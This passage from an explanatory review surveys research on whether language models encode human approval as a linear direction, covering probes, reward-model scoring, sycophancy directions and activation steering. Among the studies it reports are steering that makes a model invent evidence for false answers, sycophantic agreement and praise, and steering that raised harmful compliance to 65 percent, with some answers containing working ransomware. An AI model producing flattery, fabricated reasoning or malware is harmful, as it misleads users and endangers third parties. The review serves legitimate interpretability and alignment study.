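The models have information about which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues asked what each phrase was "a matter of", the models chose the annotators' standard 81 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. This information affects the verdict only a little. In seven of eight models, removing a direction associated with moral words weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11 percent, and weakened other verdicts less or not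 at all.

Each pair differs on one standard, so a general good-bad direction gives the right answer for all of them. A harder test would use acts that are good by one standard and bad by another, such as a rude warning that saves someone's life. If the general direction gave such an act a middling score, a developer would need the extra information about standards to tell what people think of it.

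That information may be organized by type of moral concern. Moral Foundations Theory, from social psychology, sorts these concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these foundations correspond to highly separable directions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found that the directions are distinct but not independent. The cosine similarity between directions for different foundations averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. What they share might be morality, but the study didn't rule out emotional intensity.

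These probes learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, not right from wrong. Standing by a friend and betraying a friend both concern loyalty, so a high score on a loyalty direction shows that a sentence is about loyalty, but not whether people would approve of what it describes.

### Named values

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained only on abstract discussion of a value could detect the same value in a concrete case. They trained probes for ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity and patriotism, in six open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. The training texts either discussed the value in the abstract or were unrelated to it, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it related to the value.

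In one test story, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The word "curiosity" never appears, but a probe that has learned the concept should respond. In all six models, probes scored texts about the value they were trained to detect higher than texts about other values, both for stories like this one and for written reasoning about a decision. This is good evidence that the probes had learned more than a list of words.

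Steering along a probe's direction changed whether a model considered an event relevant to the value and which of two actions it chose, but not whether it considered an abstract description relevant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. But they had removed the concrete cases on which a model was nearly certain, while the models were nearly certain about most of the abstract descriptions. A judgement that starts close to 0 or 100 percent has little room to move, which could explain the difference without any anchors.

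Like the loyalty direction, a curiosity probe indicates what a text is about, so it would presumably also respond to a story in which a child's curiosity causes a house fire. To predict approval from named values, a developer would need to know how much weight people give each value and what they do when values conflict. Another weakness is that the labels came from GPT-4o, and the additional check on the stories used three other language models rather than people.

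*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studies directions for the values that a model expresses in its own answers. The researchers collected answers to real users' questions, some from a model with no special instructions and some from a model instructed to hold a value such as benevolence or power. For each condition, they computed a value's direction as the difference of means between answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't.

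The two directions for the same value overlapped only partly. The part found only under instructions also made the model follow instructions more closely on unrelated tasks. A direction derived by asking a model to play someone who values benevolence may therefore capture some instruction-following as well as benevolence.

### How a reward model scores a reply

Reward models are the most direct case of a learned approval direction, because developers fit them to people's judgements. A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that turns the activation at the last token, *h*, into a single score:

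r = w·h + b

Here *w* is a vector of learned weights and *b* is a constant. A linear probe uses the same calculation, so *w* is a direction that the developers fitted to human preferences.

The training data consist of comparisons in which a person saw two replies to the same prompt and chose one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to analyse comparisons, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

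P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The loss for a comparison is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss.

Suppose *w* = (0.5, 0.3) and *b* = 0.1, and the activations for two replies are *h_A* = (2, 1) and *h_B* = (1, −1). Reply A scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 = 1.4, and reply B scores 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.3. The difference is 1.1, so the model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.1) = 0.75 that the person chooses A. The loss is −ln 0.75 = 0.29 if the person chose A and −ln 0.25 = 1.39 if they chose B.

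When the person chose A, training moves *w* towards the difference between the activations, *h_A* − *h_B* = (1, 2), in proportion to how far the probability of A fell short of 1. With a step size of 0.4, the change is 0.4 × 0.25 × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2), and the new direction is (0.6, 0.5). The scores become 1.8 and 0.2, the probability of A rises to 0.83, and the loss falls to 0.18.

The constant *b* cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so comparisons can't determine where zero should be. The sign of a score therefore doesn't show whether people approve of a reply. If a person compares two insulting replies, training raises the score of the less insulting one. In this respect the score measures preference rather than approval, as with the voter in the first section who prefers one of two candidates without approving of either.

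A reward model also differs from a probe because training usually changes both *w* and the network that produces *h*. A good reward model therefore doesn't show that the original language model already had an approval direction. Training may have created one, or rearranged the activations until a single direction was enough to predict approval.

### Scores for every possible one-word reply

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied what ten leading open reward models have learned in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2. Scoring every token is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token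 replies, including ones that no researcher would have thought to test.

The scores differed considerably between models. In one developer's Gemma-based model, variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" scored highest, and the lowest-scoring entries were mostly slurs and words for violence. In the same developer's Llama-based model, "freedom" scored highest, and the lowest-scoring entries were mostly fragments of computer code. Average scores ranged from −30.4 in one model to 16.6 in another, which shows how arbitrary the zero point is.

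Scores also depended on how the question was framed. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words tended to score higher, as expected if the score measures how well a reply answers the question. But non-committal replies such as "depends" scored well for both "best" and "worst", so the two sets of scores weren't simply opposites. Most models also distinguished more finely among positive words when the question was positive, and half distinguished more finely among negative words when it was negative.

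Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This was partly because positive words are more common, but some of the difference remained after Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment. The remaining difference was statistically significant in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A word's frequency is no reason to approve of what it names, so this difference is probably left over from the original training to predict text.

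The researchers compared reward models' rankings with a human ranking from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. More than 12,000 users had made 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 items. Agreement between the human ranking and a reward model's ranking averaged 0.29 on Kendall's tau, a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, 0.29 means two rankings put a random pair of items in the same order about 65 percent of the time. Pairs of reward models agreed more, at 0.55, or about 78 percent.

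| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The low rank of "Black people" is part of a wider pattern in which some models gave very low scores to words for gay people, Black people and Jews. "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring replies to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe replies that raters reject, and that the models therefore learn to penalize the names themselves.

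A reward model scores the act of giving a reply rather than the thing the reply names. A low score for "Jews" on both questions is better explained by the model having learned to avoid the subject than by it having learned an opinion about Jewish people. The result can still be harmful, because a language model trained on such scores may avoid mentioning these groups even in a favourable or educational context. Because the scores apply to giving replies, *w* also can't directly measure what people approve of in the world.

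The comparison with EloEverything is limited because its users aren't a representative sample, they see pictures, and they rank things for themselves instead of judging an assistant's answers. One-word replies are also unusual, but longer ones have other problems. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that current reward models still have biases related to length, and that their scores also depend on a reply's position and on which language model's style it resembles. A linear correction can reduce some of these biases, but not the more complex ones.

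### Values inherited from the base model

The difference between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the ten reward models again with 54 versions of the question and lists of words for agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "family" and "love"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

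The Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words. Love scored highly in both groups, but freedom scored close to it only in the Llama-based models.

These reward models came from various developers, so the researchers trained their own to isolate the cause. They started from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model and used the same preference data and settings for both. Over training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third, and then stayed roughly constant. The base models already differed in the same way before reward training, with Llama giving relatively higher probability to agency words as answers and Gemma to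 communion words.

More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and about 100,000 comparisons from a second dataset removed most of it. But reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and they still differed from both the Llama- and Gemma-based models after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained in a pair of Llama- and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings as well.

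This experiment matters for value anchoring because the same judgements by the same people produced different scores. *Features as Rewards* warned that a flexible reward model can fit limited comparisons in many ways, and here the base model seems to influence which fit training produces. Few raters can have had to choose between a reply that favours love and one that favours freedom, so the comparisons probably did little to determine which value should score higher. A developer who finds an approval direction in one model should check whether the same data give the same priorities in another.

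### Judging creative writing

A probe on an ordinary language model may sometimes predict human approval better than a reward model does. *JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark, compared the two on 95 evaluation tasks, including summaries, safety and many genres of writing. Linear probes on the activations of Qwen3-32B identified the human-preferred text 78.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for the best alternative, whether a reward model or a language model prompted for a judgement.

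The gap was largest for creative writing that experts had rated on 14 dimensions. Probes were right 96 percent of the time and reward models only 11 to 15 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The reward models must therefore have picked up something closely related to quality but scored it the wrong way round. They may have learned to reward a polished style that many raters like in an assistant but experts dislike in fiction.

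The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because they learn from labelled examples of the kind of judgement they have to make, whereas a general reward model has usually learned from conversations with an assistant. *JudgeBreak* gives this as one reason for the gap. The result shows that a probe can recover information about literary quality from the activations using a few suitable labels, but not that one direction captures quality across tasks. The best layer also varied between models, as it does for valence.

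*Beyond Correctness* gives another reason to doubt the usual linear score. It tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, with the texts in each pair matched for factual accuracy and length so that the models couldn't rely on either. Standard reward models picked the text people preferred only 52.7 percent of the time, while models that wrote out their reasoning before scoring reached 81.8 percent. Some judgements of quality may depend on weighing several features of a text, which a model can do better in several steps than in one reading of its final activation.

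The kind of comparison used in training also matters. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit for LitBench, a benchmark of creative writing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose judge they tested, agreed with readers 73 percent of the time, and they trained reward models on the story pairs to improve on this. But Reddit readers and literary experts may want different things from a story, so a model that predicts one group's preferences may not predict the other's.

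### Whose approval the score represents

A reward model's score, often described as human preference, reflects the preferences of particular crowdworkers who follow the developer's guidelines. These guidelines may tell them to favour harmless replies, for example, so the score mixes the developer's standards with the raters' own. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models with people's opinions on controversial topics and found that the models matched several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes.

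The Bradley-Terry loss can also hide disagreement. Suppose that 60 residents prefer a reply that supports the bypass from the first section, and 40 shopkeepers prefer one that opposes it. If the model isn't given the judge's identity, it minimizes its loss by giving the first reply a 0.6 probability of being preferred, which requires a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. It would learn the same difference from 100 nearly indifferent people who each chose the first reply 60 percent of the time, so we can't tell from the scores whether people disagree or are nearly indifferent.

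The mix of raters then determines the result. If the developer recruits 20 more shopkeepers, the vote becomes 60 to 60 and the score difference falls to zero, although no rater has changed their mind. If the developer recruits another 20, the reply opposing the bypass would score higher.

Better ways of reading a model's activations don't remove this problem. In *JudgeBreak*, every method stayed close to chance where annotators disagreed about quality, and none exceeded 57 percent on preferences collected across cultures. A probe that receives only the text can't give different answers for the resident and the shopkeeper. The developer would need to add information about who is judging or fit a separate direction for each group. Prompting a reward model to represent a particular group may not be enough, since Elle found that such prompts didn't overcome the mismatch.

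## Telling approval apart from agreement, confidence and the model's own preferences

People who approve of a plan usually agree with the arguments for it, expect it to work and would choose it themselves. Language models learn from text in which these attitudes occur together, so a direction that looks like approval could represent any of them. Three studies of open models each found a direction that could be mistaken for approval, and their experiments help show what each one tracks.

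### One axis for "good" and "true"

The first section cited work by Lu and colleagues as a reason to doubt separability. They call their direction the Valence-Assent Axis and think it represents both what a model finds good (valence) and which claims it accepts (assent). They gave their main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", covering 40 topics. The model judged each statement in two formats, by answering A for support or B for opposition, and by giving a number from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support).

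To find the axis, they used 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer. The axis is the first principal component of these activations and accounts for 26.3 percent of their variance. They read it about 60 percent of the way through the model, in a band of layers where the two answer formats gave similar components.

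Lu and colleagues built two comparison axes in the same way. For the valence axis, the model classified 80 words, such as "correct" and "incorrect", as positive or negative. For the truth axis, it judged 100 claims about alphabetical order, such as "a" coming before "b", as right or wrong. They then scored the same activations on different axes and correlated the scores. The Valence-Assent Axis correlated at 0.964 with the valence axis and 0.995 with the truth axis. Another truth axis, derived from 1,000 simple sums, half of them wrong, correlated with it at 0.988.

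A direct comparison of the vectors gives only 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth, so the axes are less alike than these figures suggest. Different directions can produce nearly the same scores when the activations fall into two clusters, as in the earlier example with favourable reviews at (1, 1) and unfavourable ones at (−1, −1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles but give those reviews identical scores. Distinguishing the directions would require activations at points such as (1, −1), which here might come from true claims that describe something bad. The 0.995 is therefore weaker evidence that the axes can't be separated than it first seems.

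The steering results are more worrying. Adding the axis to the activations made the model more supportive of the value statements and more likely to judge news headlines as positive, but it also distorted the model's reasoning. In one test, the model had to think before answering 30 factual questions, such as whether more than 20 percent of Americans have passports. When Lu and colleagues steered it towards the wrong answer, it often invented evidence for that answer. They estimate that steering at full strength multiplied the odds of this, relative to sound reasoning, by about 19. A developer who used this axis to make a model favour something could also make it accept false claims.

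### Goodness or assent

The axis might track agreement and have little to do with goodness. Someone who agrees with the sentence "smoking should be banned" disapproves of smoking. Because Lu and colleagues derived the axis from verdicts on sentences, it should place support for the ban at its favourable end. The axis's close match with alphabetical order also suggests that it tracks agreement, since people agree that "a" comes before "b" but don't think of this as good.

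The axis can't just track the word "yes", because the prompts used to find the axes asked for letters, numbers, "right" or "wrong", or "positive" or "negative". Steering also affected which of two words the model picked when the prompt was only a row of Xs followed by the two options. That prompt contains no claim to agree with, so steering along an axis that tracked only agreement should have had little effect.

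Still, each task that produced an axis had an affirmative answer, such as "support", "positive" or "right". None of Lu and colleagues' published prompts reverses the question, for example by asking whether the model opposes a statement. Reversing it would flip the scores if the axis tracks assent, but leave them unchanged if it tracks goodness. Lu and colleagues also read the activations just before the model answers, when the coming answer is likely to influence them strongly.

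Their results for all eight models give some further evidence. The first two columns of figures compare the Valence-Assent Axis directly with the other axes. The last two give AUCs for how well scores in the alphabetical-order task predicted each model's own answers and the correct answers.

| Model | Similarity to valence axis | Similarity to truth axis | AUC for the model's answers | AUC for correct answers |
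|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.327 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.684 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.555 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.677 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.556 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.473 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.595 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 |

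In seven of the eight models, the scores predicted the model's answers better than they predicted the truth. The gap was widest in Gemma-2-9B, which got only 51 percent of the questions right. This fits the view that the scores reflect what the model accepts. Qwen2.5-72B was the exception. Its scores matched the truth almost perfectly, although it answered only 78 percent of the questions correctly.

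The similarity figures are inconclusive because the axis is closer to truth in five models and closer to valence in three. Overall, the study gives good evidence that the axis represents assent. The evidence that it also represents goodness is weaker because it comes mainly from the headlines and the word choices.

### Agreement and praise

Other studies have separated agreement from favourable evaluation more successfully. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) defines agreement as adopting a user's position, and praise as evaluating the position or the user positively. A reply can call an essay beautifully argued and still reject its conclusion. Models can make a similar distinction when asked to label text. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) found that models' stance labels differed from their sentiment labels more than their valence labels did.

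*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) looked for this distinction in activations, using differences of means to find directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement (going along with a user to please them) and sycophantic praise. The two agreement directions began to diverge around layer 10, and their cosine similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, although they became somewhat more similar again from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer.

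This is good evidence that models represent praising someone differently from agreeing with them. But here the model itself is praising a user, and a direction that produces flattery may not track whether people approve of the events in a story.

Steering also may not work as the geometry suggests, even when representations are separate. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different subspaces. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity was 0.153, compared with 0.317 for random splits of the same activations. Steering sharply reduced sycophantic agreement, while agreement with correct claims about hard facts stayed above 70 percent. The steering direction overlapped almost equally with both subspaces, so the overlap doesn't explain this difference, and a developer could not have predicted it from the separation alone.

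### Confidence in the current course

Even a direction built from a user's approval can track something else. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a representation of value in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning how well the current course is likely to turn out. They used 300 conversations in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the part of an assistant playing a guessing game. The assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash or mentioning a gemstone, and the user replies only "+1" or "−1", so the user's approval is the reward. The assistant discovers the criterion between the second and sixth paragraphs, and from then on succeeds at the first attempt.

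The axis comes from the first paragraph after the discovery. If the criterion is a dash, that paragraph might be "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The words before the dash come before success and the words after it follow success. The researchers computed the average difference between the two parts in Qwen3-8B:

v = (1/N) Σ (mean activation after meeting the criterion − mean activation before meeting it)

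The sum runs over the N conversations. A text's score is the average cosine similarity between *v* and the activations of its tokens. On 25 new criteria, the axis separated tokens before success from tokens after it with an AUC above 0.95.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the axis works outside the game by giving the model 455 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then asking, "Do you think your answer is correct?" Axis scores were higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the pattern reversed, which shows that the value axis doesn't simply respond to "yes". The work on the Valence-Assent Axis lacks this control.

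Steering passed the same test. Pushing the model towards high value made it more likely to say that a partial solution would succeed, and less likely to say "yes" to the inverted question. The model also became less likely to interrupt itself with words such as "Wait" and change its approach. In programming tasks, it wrote shorter solutions with fewer explanatory comments.

In the guessing game, the user's approval and the assistant's confidence rise together. To learn more about what the axis tracks, Jiang and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train 50 versions of the model, each to pick a particular word from a short list. The share of trials in which the preferred word scored highest on the value axis rose from 21 percent, close to chance, to 36.2 percent. The axis therefore reflected part of the new preference, although nothing in the training concerned value or confidence.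 But it missed much of it, since the trained models chose the preferred word 88 percent of the time.

The change also depended on where the word appeared. In ten of the trained models, the preferred word's share of top scores rose from 24.1 to 35.9 percent when the word was in the assistant's reply, but only from 19.3 to 20.2 percent when it was in the user's list of options.

The strongest evidence comes from steering the options themselves. Jiang and colleagues raised the value of one word in the user's list, but the untrained model didn't choose it more often. The model chose the word about 38 percent of the time without steering and less often with strong steering in either direction. If the axis represented how good each option was, raising a word's value should have made the model more likely to choose it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the assistant's confidence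 in its own course, which fits their results well.

Jiang and colleagues describe a second direction, the boundary axis, that is a better candidate for representing approval. It contrasts the paragraph in which the assistant first meets the criterion, before any positive feedback, with the next paragraph, written after that feedback. After preference training, preferred words scored higher on this axis both in the user's list and in the reply. Steering an option along the axis raised how often the model chose it from 37.7 to 44.1 percent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the axis encodes how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to earn the user's approval.

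The way they built the boundary axis suggests a narrower reading. Both paragraphs meet the criterion, so the user approves of both. The main difference is that the assistant has evidence of this approval when it writes the later one. The axis might represent an expectation of approval, or the effect of having just received some. Either way, the approval is one user's judgment of the assistant's work by an arbitrary standard. The experiments don't show whether the axis also predicts what people think of acts such as lying or giving to charity.

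A different method has produced a direction much like the value axis. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov trained a small Qwen model to navigate a maze and compared its activations after good and bad outcomes. Steering towards the bad end made the model express doubt about its answers and backtrack. The direction's cosine similarity with the main valence component of a set of emotion vectors was only 0.12. Williams points out that doing well differs from feeling good, since a calm chess player can follow who is winning without feeling pleasure. Success also differs from approval, since people can disapprove of a burglary that goes to plan.

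### Preferences that change with the persona

Human approval could also be confused with the model's own preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, including mathematics problems, everyday questions and harmful requests. They used a relative of the Bradley-Terry model to convert the choices into a score for each task. They trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations at the end of the prompt, and used its weights as a preference vector. At the layers they used for steering, predicted and actual scores for new tasks correlated at 0.874 in Gemma and 0.946 in Qwen.

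If a model likes mathematics, a probe that only detects mathematics will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore had the model adopt biographies that differed in a single sentence. In one version, the character is fascinated by talks on AI, and in another, the character finds them painfully dull. When they compared the two versions, the probe ranked the task that matched the changed interest first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. The tasks were the same in both versions, so topic recognition alone can't explain the result.

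The preference vector also separates true claims from false ones. The researchers kept only claims that Gemma judged correctly in its normal role. In that role, true claims scored on average 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones, but the difference reversed to −1.84 when the prompt told the model that it was a compulsive liar. The vector therefore seems to follow what the current role favours, which for an ordinary assistant includes telling the truth. This could also explain part of the overlap between "good" and "true" that Lu and colleagues found, since all their experiments used models trained as assistants.

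Steering with the vector strongly controls Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues added it at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. Reversing the direction changed the probability of choosing a task by 0.94, where 1 would be complete control. In a small pilot on Qwen, the change was 0.06, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better. But Gemma's choices don't depend on the vector, since 98 to 99 percent stayed the same when the researchers ablated it.

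They then tested whether the vector works for other personas (characters that a prompt tells the model to play), including Damien Kross, who takes pleasure in other people's suffering. This evil persona's task scores correlated at about −0.15 with the normal assistant's, so their tastes are slightly opposed. Yet a probe trained only on the normal assistant predicted the evil persona's scores with a correlation of 0.24. Steering with the assistant's vector also moved the share of choices that went to the steered task from 6 to 94 percent. It could make the evil persona choose a benign task over a harmful one, which is evidence that the vector does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

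The evidence is less clear on how much the personas share. Across all 42 pairings of seven personas, a probe trained on one persona predicted another's scores better than the first persona's own scores did. But the predictions leaned towards the training persona. For personas other than the assistant, their average correlation was 0.67 with the training persona's scores and only 0.43 with the scores of the persona they were meant to predict. The probes' vectors also had an average cosine similarity of 0.09. Gilg and colleagues argue that probes with different weights can read the same underlying feature. The steering results support this, since the assistant's vector controlled choices under every prompted persona they tested.

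Personas may stop sharing preference information when the model's weights change. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe predicted the sadist's scores at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the assistant's at 0.05. Probes transferred better to a set of characters fine-tuned from a small Llama model. They claim only that some preference information transfers across the prompted personas, and say the picture is not yet conclusive.

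Whatever the personas share is not a representation of human approval. A direction for human approval should give ransomware a low score no matter which character the model is playing. But steering Gemma in its normal role towards higher preference raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent, and some of its answers included working ransomware. The same kind of steering made its answers to open-ended questions more evil under the evil persona, but not in the normal role.

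Wanting to do something is also different from approving of it. Many people approve of firefighting but would never choose to do it. The preference vector comes from choices between tasks the model might perform, so it would not separate the two even if the model's values matched people's perfectly.

When Gilg and colleagues increased the number of personas from one to four while keeping the number of training tasks at 2,000, the average correlation for a new persona rose from 0.49 to 0.71. An approval direction might likewise work better for a new group of people if it were fitted to the judgements of several groups rather than one.

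### A crossed test

To separate approval from agreement, confidence and the model's own preferences, researchers need examples in which each varies independently. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used this method to separate moral goodness from good grammar and from high prices. They described 17 acts, ranging from very immoral to very moral, with four levels of grammatical error each, which gave 68 sentences. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), while Qwen2.5-7B's correlated at 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model rated a well-formed sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 and one about paying for clean water 9.29.

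In another 68 sentences, the researchers placed a cheap or expensive object, such as a watch, in the background of each act. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the acts, but at only 0.30 with the objects' real prices. Some commercial models also mixed economic value with morality. GPT-5.4 nano kept grammar and morality apart, but its economic ratings correlated at 0.46 with moral ratings.

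Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings matched people's closely (0.97) and were unaffected by grammar and price, but moral content interfered with its economic ratings. When Cho and colleagues reversed the model's activations along the moral direction, the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The accuracy of the moral ratings is encouraging for anyone who wants to read approval from a model. The results are less encouraging for steering, because changing activations along the moral direction also changed other judgements.

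A similar test for approval could start by crossing it with pleasantness.

| | Most people approve | Most people disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant for the person | On Tuesday, Ana danced with the residents of a care home. | On Tuesday, Ben enjoyed a fine dinner with money he stole from a charity. |
| Unpleasant for the person | On Tuesday, Carla had a painful operation to give a stranger her kidney. | On Tuesday, Dev crawled through a filthy drain to rob an old woman's house. |

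Pleasantness here means how the act feels to the person doing it. Reading about Ben's dinner may make raters angry, so they should score the character's feelings, their own feelings and their approval separately. The researchers could then check that approval and pleasantness are uncorrelated across the full set of sentences.

Researchers could vary whether these sentences are true by giving the model a diary of the week, followed by one of the sentences as a claim about that week. If the diary puts the operation on Tuesday, changing "Tuesday" to "Friday" makes the sentence false without changing the act it describes. Each of the four kinds of sentence would then have a true and a false version, making eight kinds.

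The researchers would keep each sentence the same and change only whose approval they ask about, so they need acts that people judge differently. "On Tuesday, Omar spent a happy morning hunting deer" describes a pleasant act that a hunting club would approve of and an animal-rights group would condemn. "On Tuesday, Lena went hungry all day for a religious fast" describes an unpleasant one that her congregation might praise and her doctor might criticize.

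To separate approval from agreement, half of the questions should also ask whether the group would object, so that "yes" no longer implies approval. The researchers should then repeat the test with the model playing different personas to separate the group's approval from the model's own preferences. A hunting club's opinion of Omar doesn't depend on whether the model is acting as an assistant or a sadist.

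To see why the mixed cases matter, suppose a direction gives these average scores to the four kinds of sentence.

| | Approved | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 3 | 1 |
| Unpleasant | 1 | −1 |

The effect of approval is the average score of the approved sentences minus that of the disapproved ones, (3 + 1)/2 − (1 − 1)/2 = 2. The effect of pleasantness is the average score of the pleasant sentences minus that of the unpleasant ones, which is also (3 + 1)/2 − (1 − 1)/2 = 2, so the direction responds equally to both. Researchers who used only sentences like Ana's and Dev's would get scores of 3 and −1 and could easily conclude that the direction responds only to approval.

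A separable direction would show a large effect of approval and effects close to zero for pleasantness, truth, the wording of the question and the persona. Steering along it should change the model's prediction of whether the hunting club approves of Omar's morning, but not its answers about whether he enjoyed it or which day he went.

### Cells that existing experiments fill

Existing experiments cover parts of this design.

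| Study | What it varies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Answer format; goodness and truth, in separate sets of items | True statements about bad acts, false ones about good acts, reversed questions, named approvers |
| Jiang and colleagues | The wording of the question; whether a word is in the prompt or the reply | Pleasantness, people's approval of acts, users with different standards |
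| Gilg and colleagues | Truth, harm and political stance, each under different personas | Pleasantness, approval by anyone other than the persona |
| Cho and colleagues | Morality against grammar and price | True and false versions, groups that disagree |

There is much more evidence about things that are both pleasant and approved of, or both unpleasant and disapproved of, than about mixed cases, because ordinary examples, like the activities in the study of Claude's emotion vectors, tend not to be mixed. Cho and colleagues come closest to covering the mixed cases in a supplementary analysis that combines pleasant clauses with immoral scenarios and unpleasant clauses with moral ones. Their items could provide all four combinations of pleasantness and moral judgement, but not of pleasantness and approval by other standards.

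Gilg and colleagues vary both the truth of a statement and the model's persona, but their true and false statements concern everyday facts, not acts that people might praise or condemn. Their political statements come closest to varying who approves. In Qwen, the scores of partisan claims reversed when the prompt changed the persona from a Democrat to a Republican. In Gemma, the gap in scores was large for the Democrat and close to zero for the Republican. But the model was playing the partisan each time, so the scores could reflect the character's own preferences.

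None of these experiments changes only whose approval the question is about while keeping the sentence and the model's role fixed. The bypass example from the first section could be used to do this. The model would read one description of the road, then answer one question about whether the residents approve and another about whether the shopkeepers do. A direction that represents approval would have to give a different reading for each group.

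## Proposals to anchor an AI's values on a learned concept, and the main objection

To anchor a model's values on a direction that passed this test, a developer would also need a way to make the model pursue what the direction represents, and a reason to expect good results. Several alignment researchers have proposed ways to do this, mostly in essays that rely on argument rather than experiments.

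Proponents argue that a capable model learns human concepts because they help it predict, and that one of these concepts is what people value. They say developers can locate that concept inside the model and then make the system pursue it.

### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth explains why very different networks might learn the same concepts. He calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarizes everything about a thing that affects what happens far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree doesn't affect someone across a field, because noise in the air between them wipes out the signal. No network can track every molecule, so any network that predicts the world well must use summaries such as "tree".

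Wentworth argues that human values can form a useful concept even though evolution assembled them haphazardly from whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. Trees are just as messy inside, but "tree" is a useful concept because you can learn a lot about other trees by studying one. He expects people to have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He put the chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values at about 70 percent. On this account, though, the concept includes only what you can infer about other people's values from one person's. It might capture what people share and lose disagreements such as the one between the residents and the shopkeepers.

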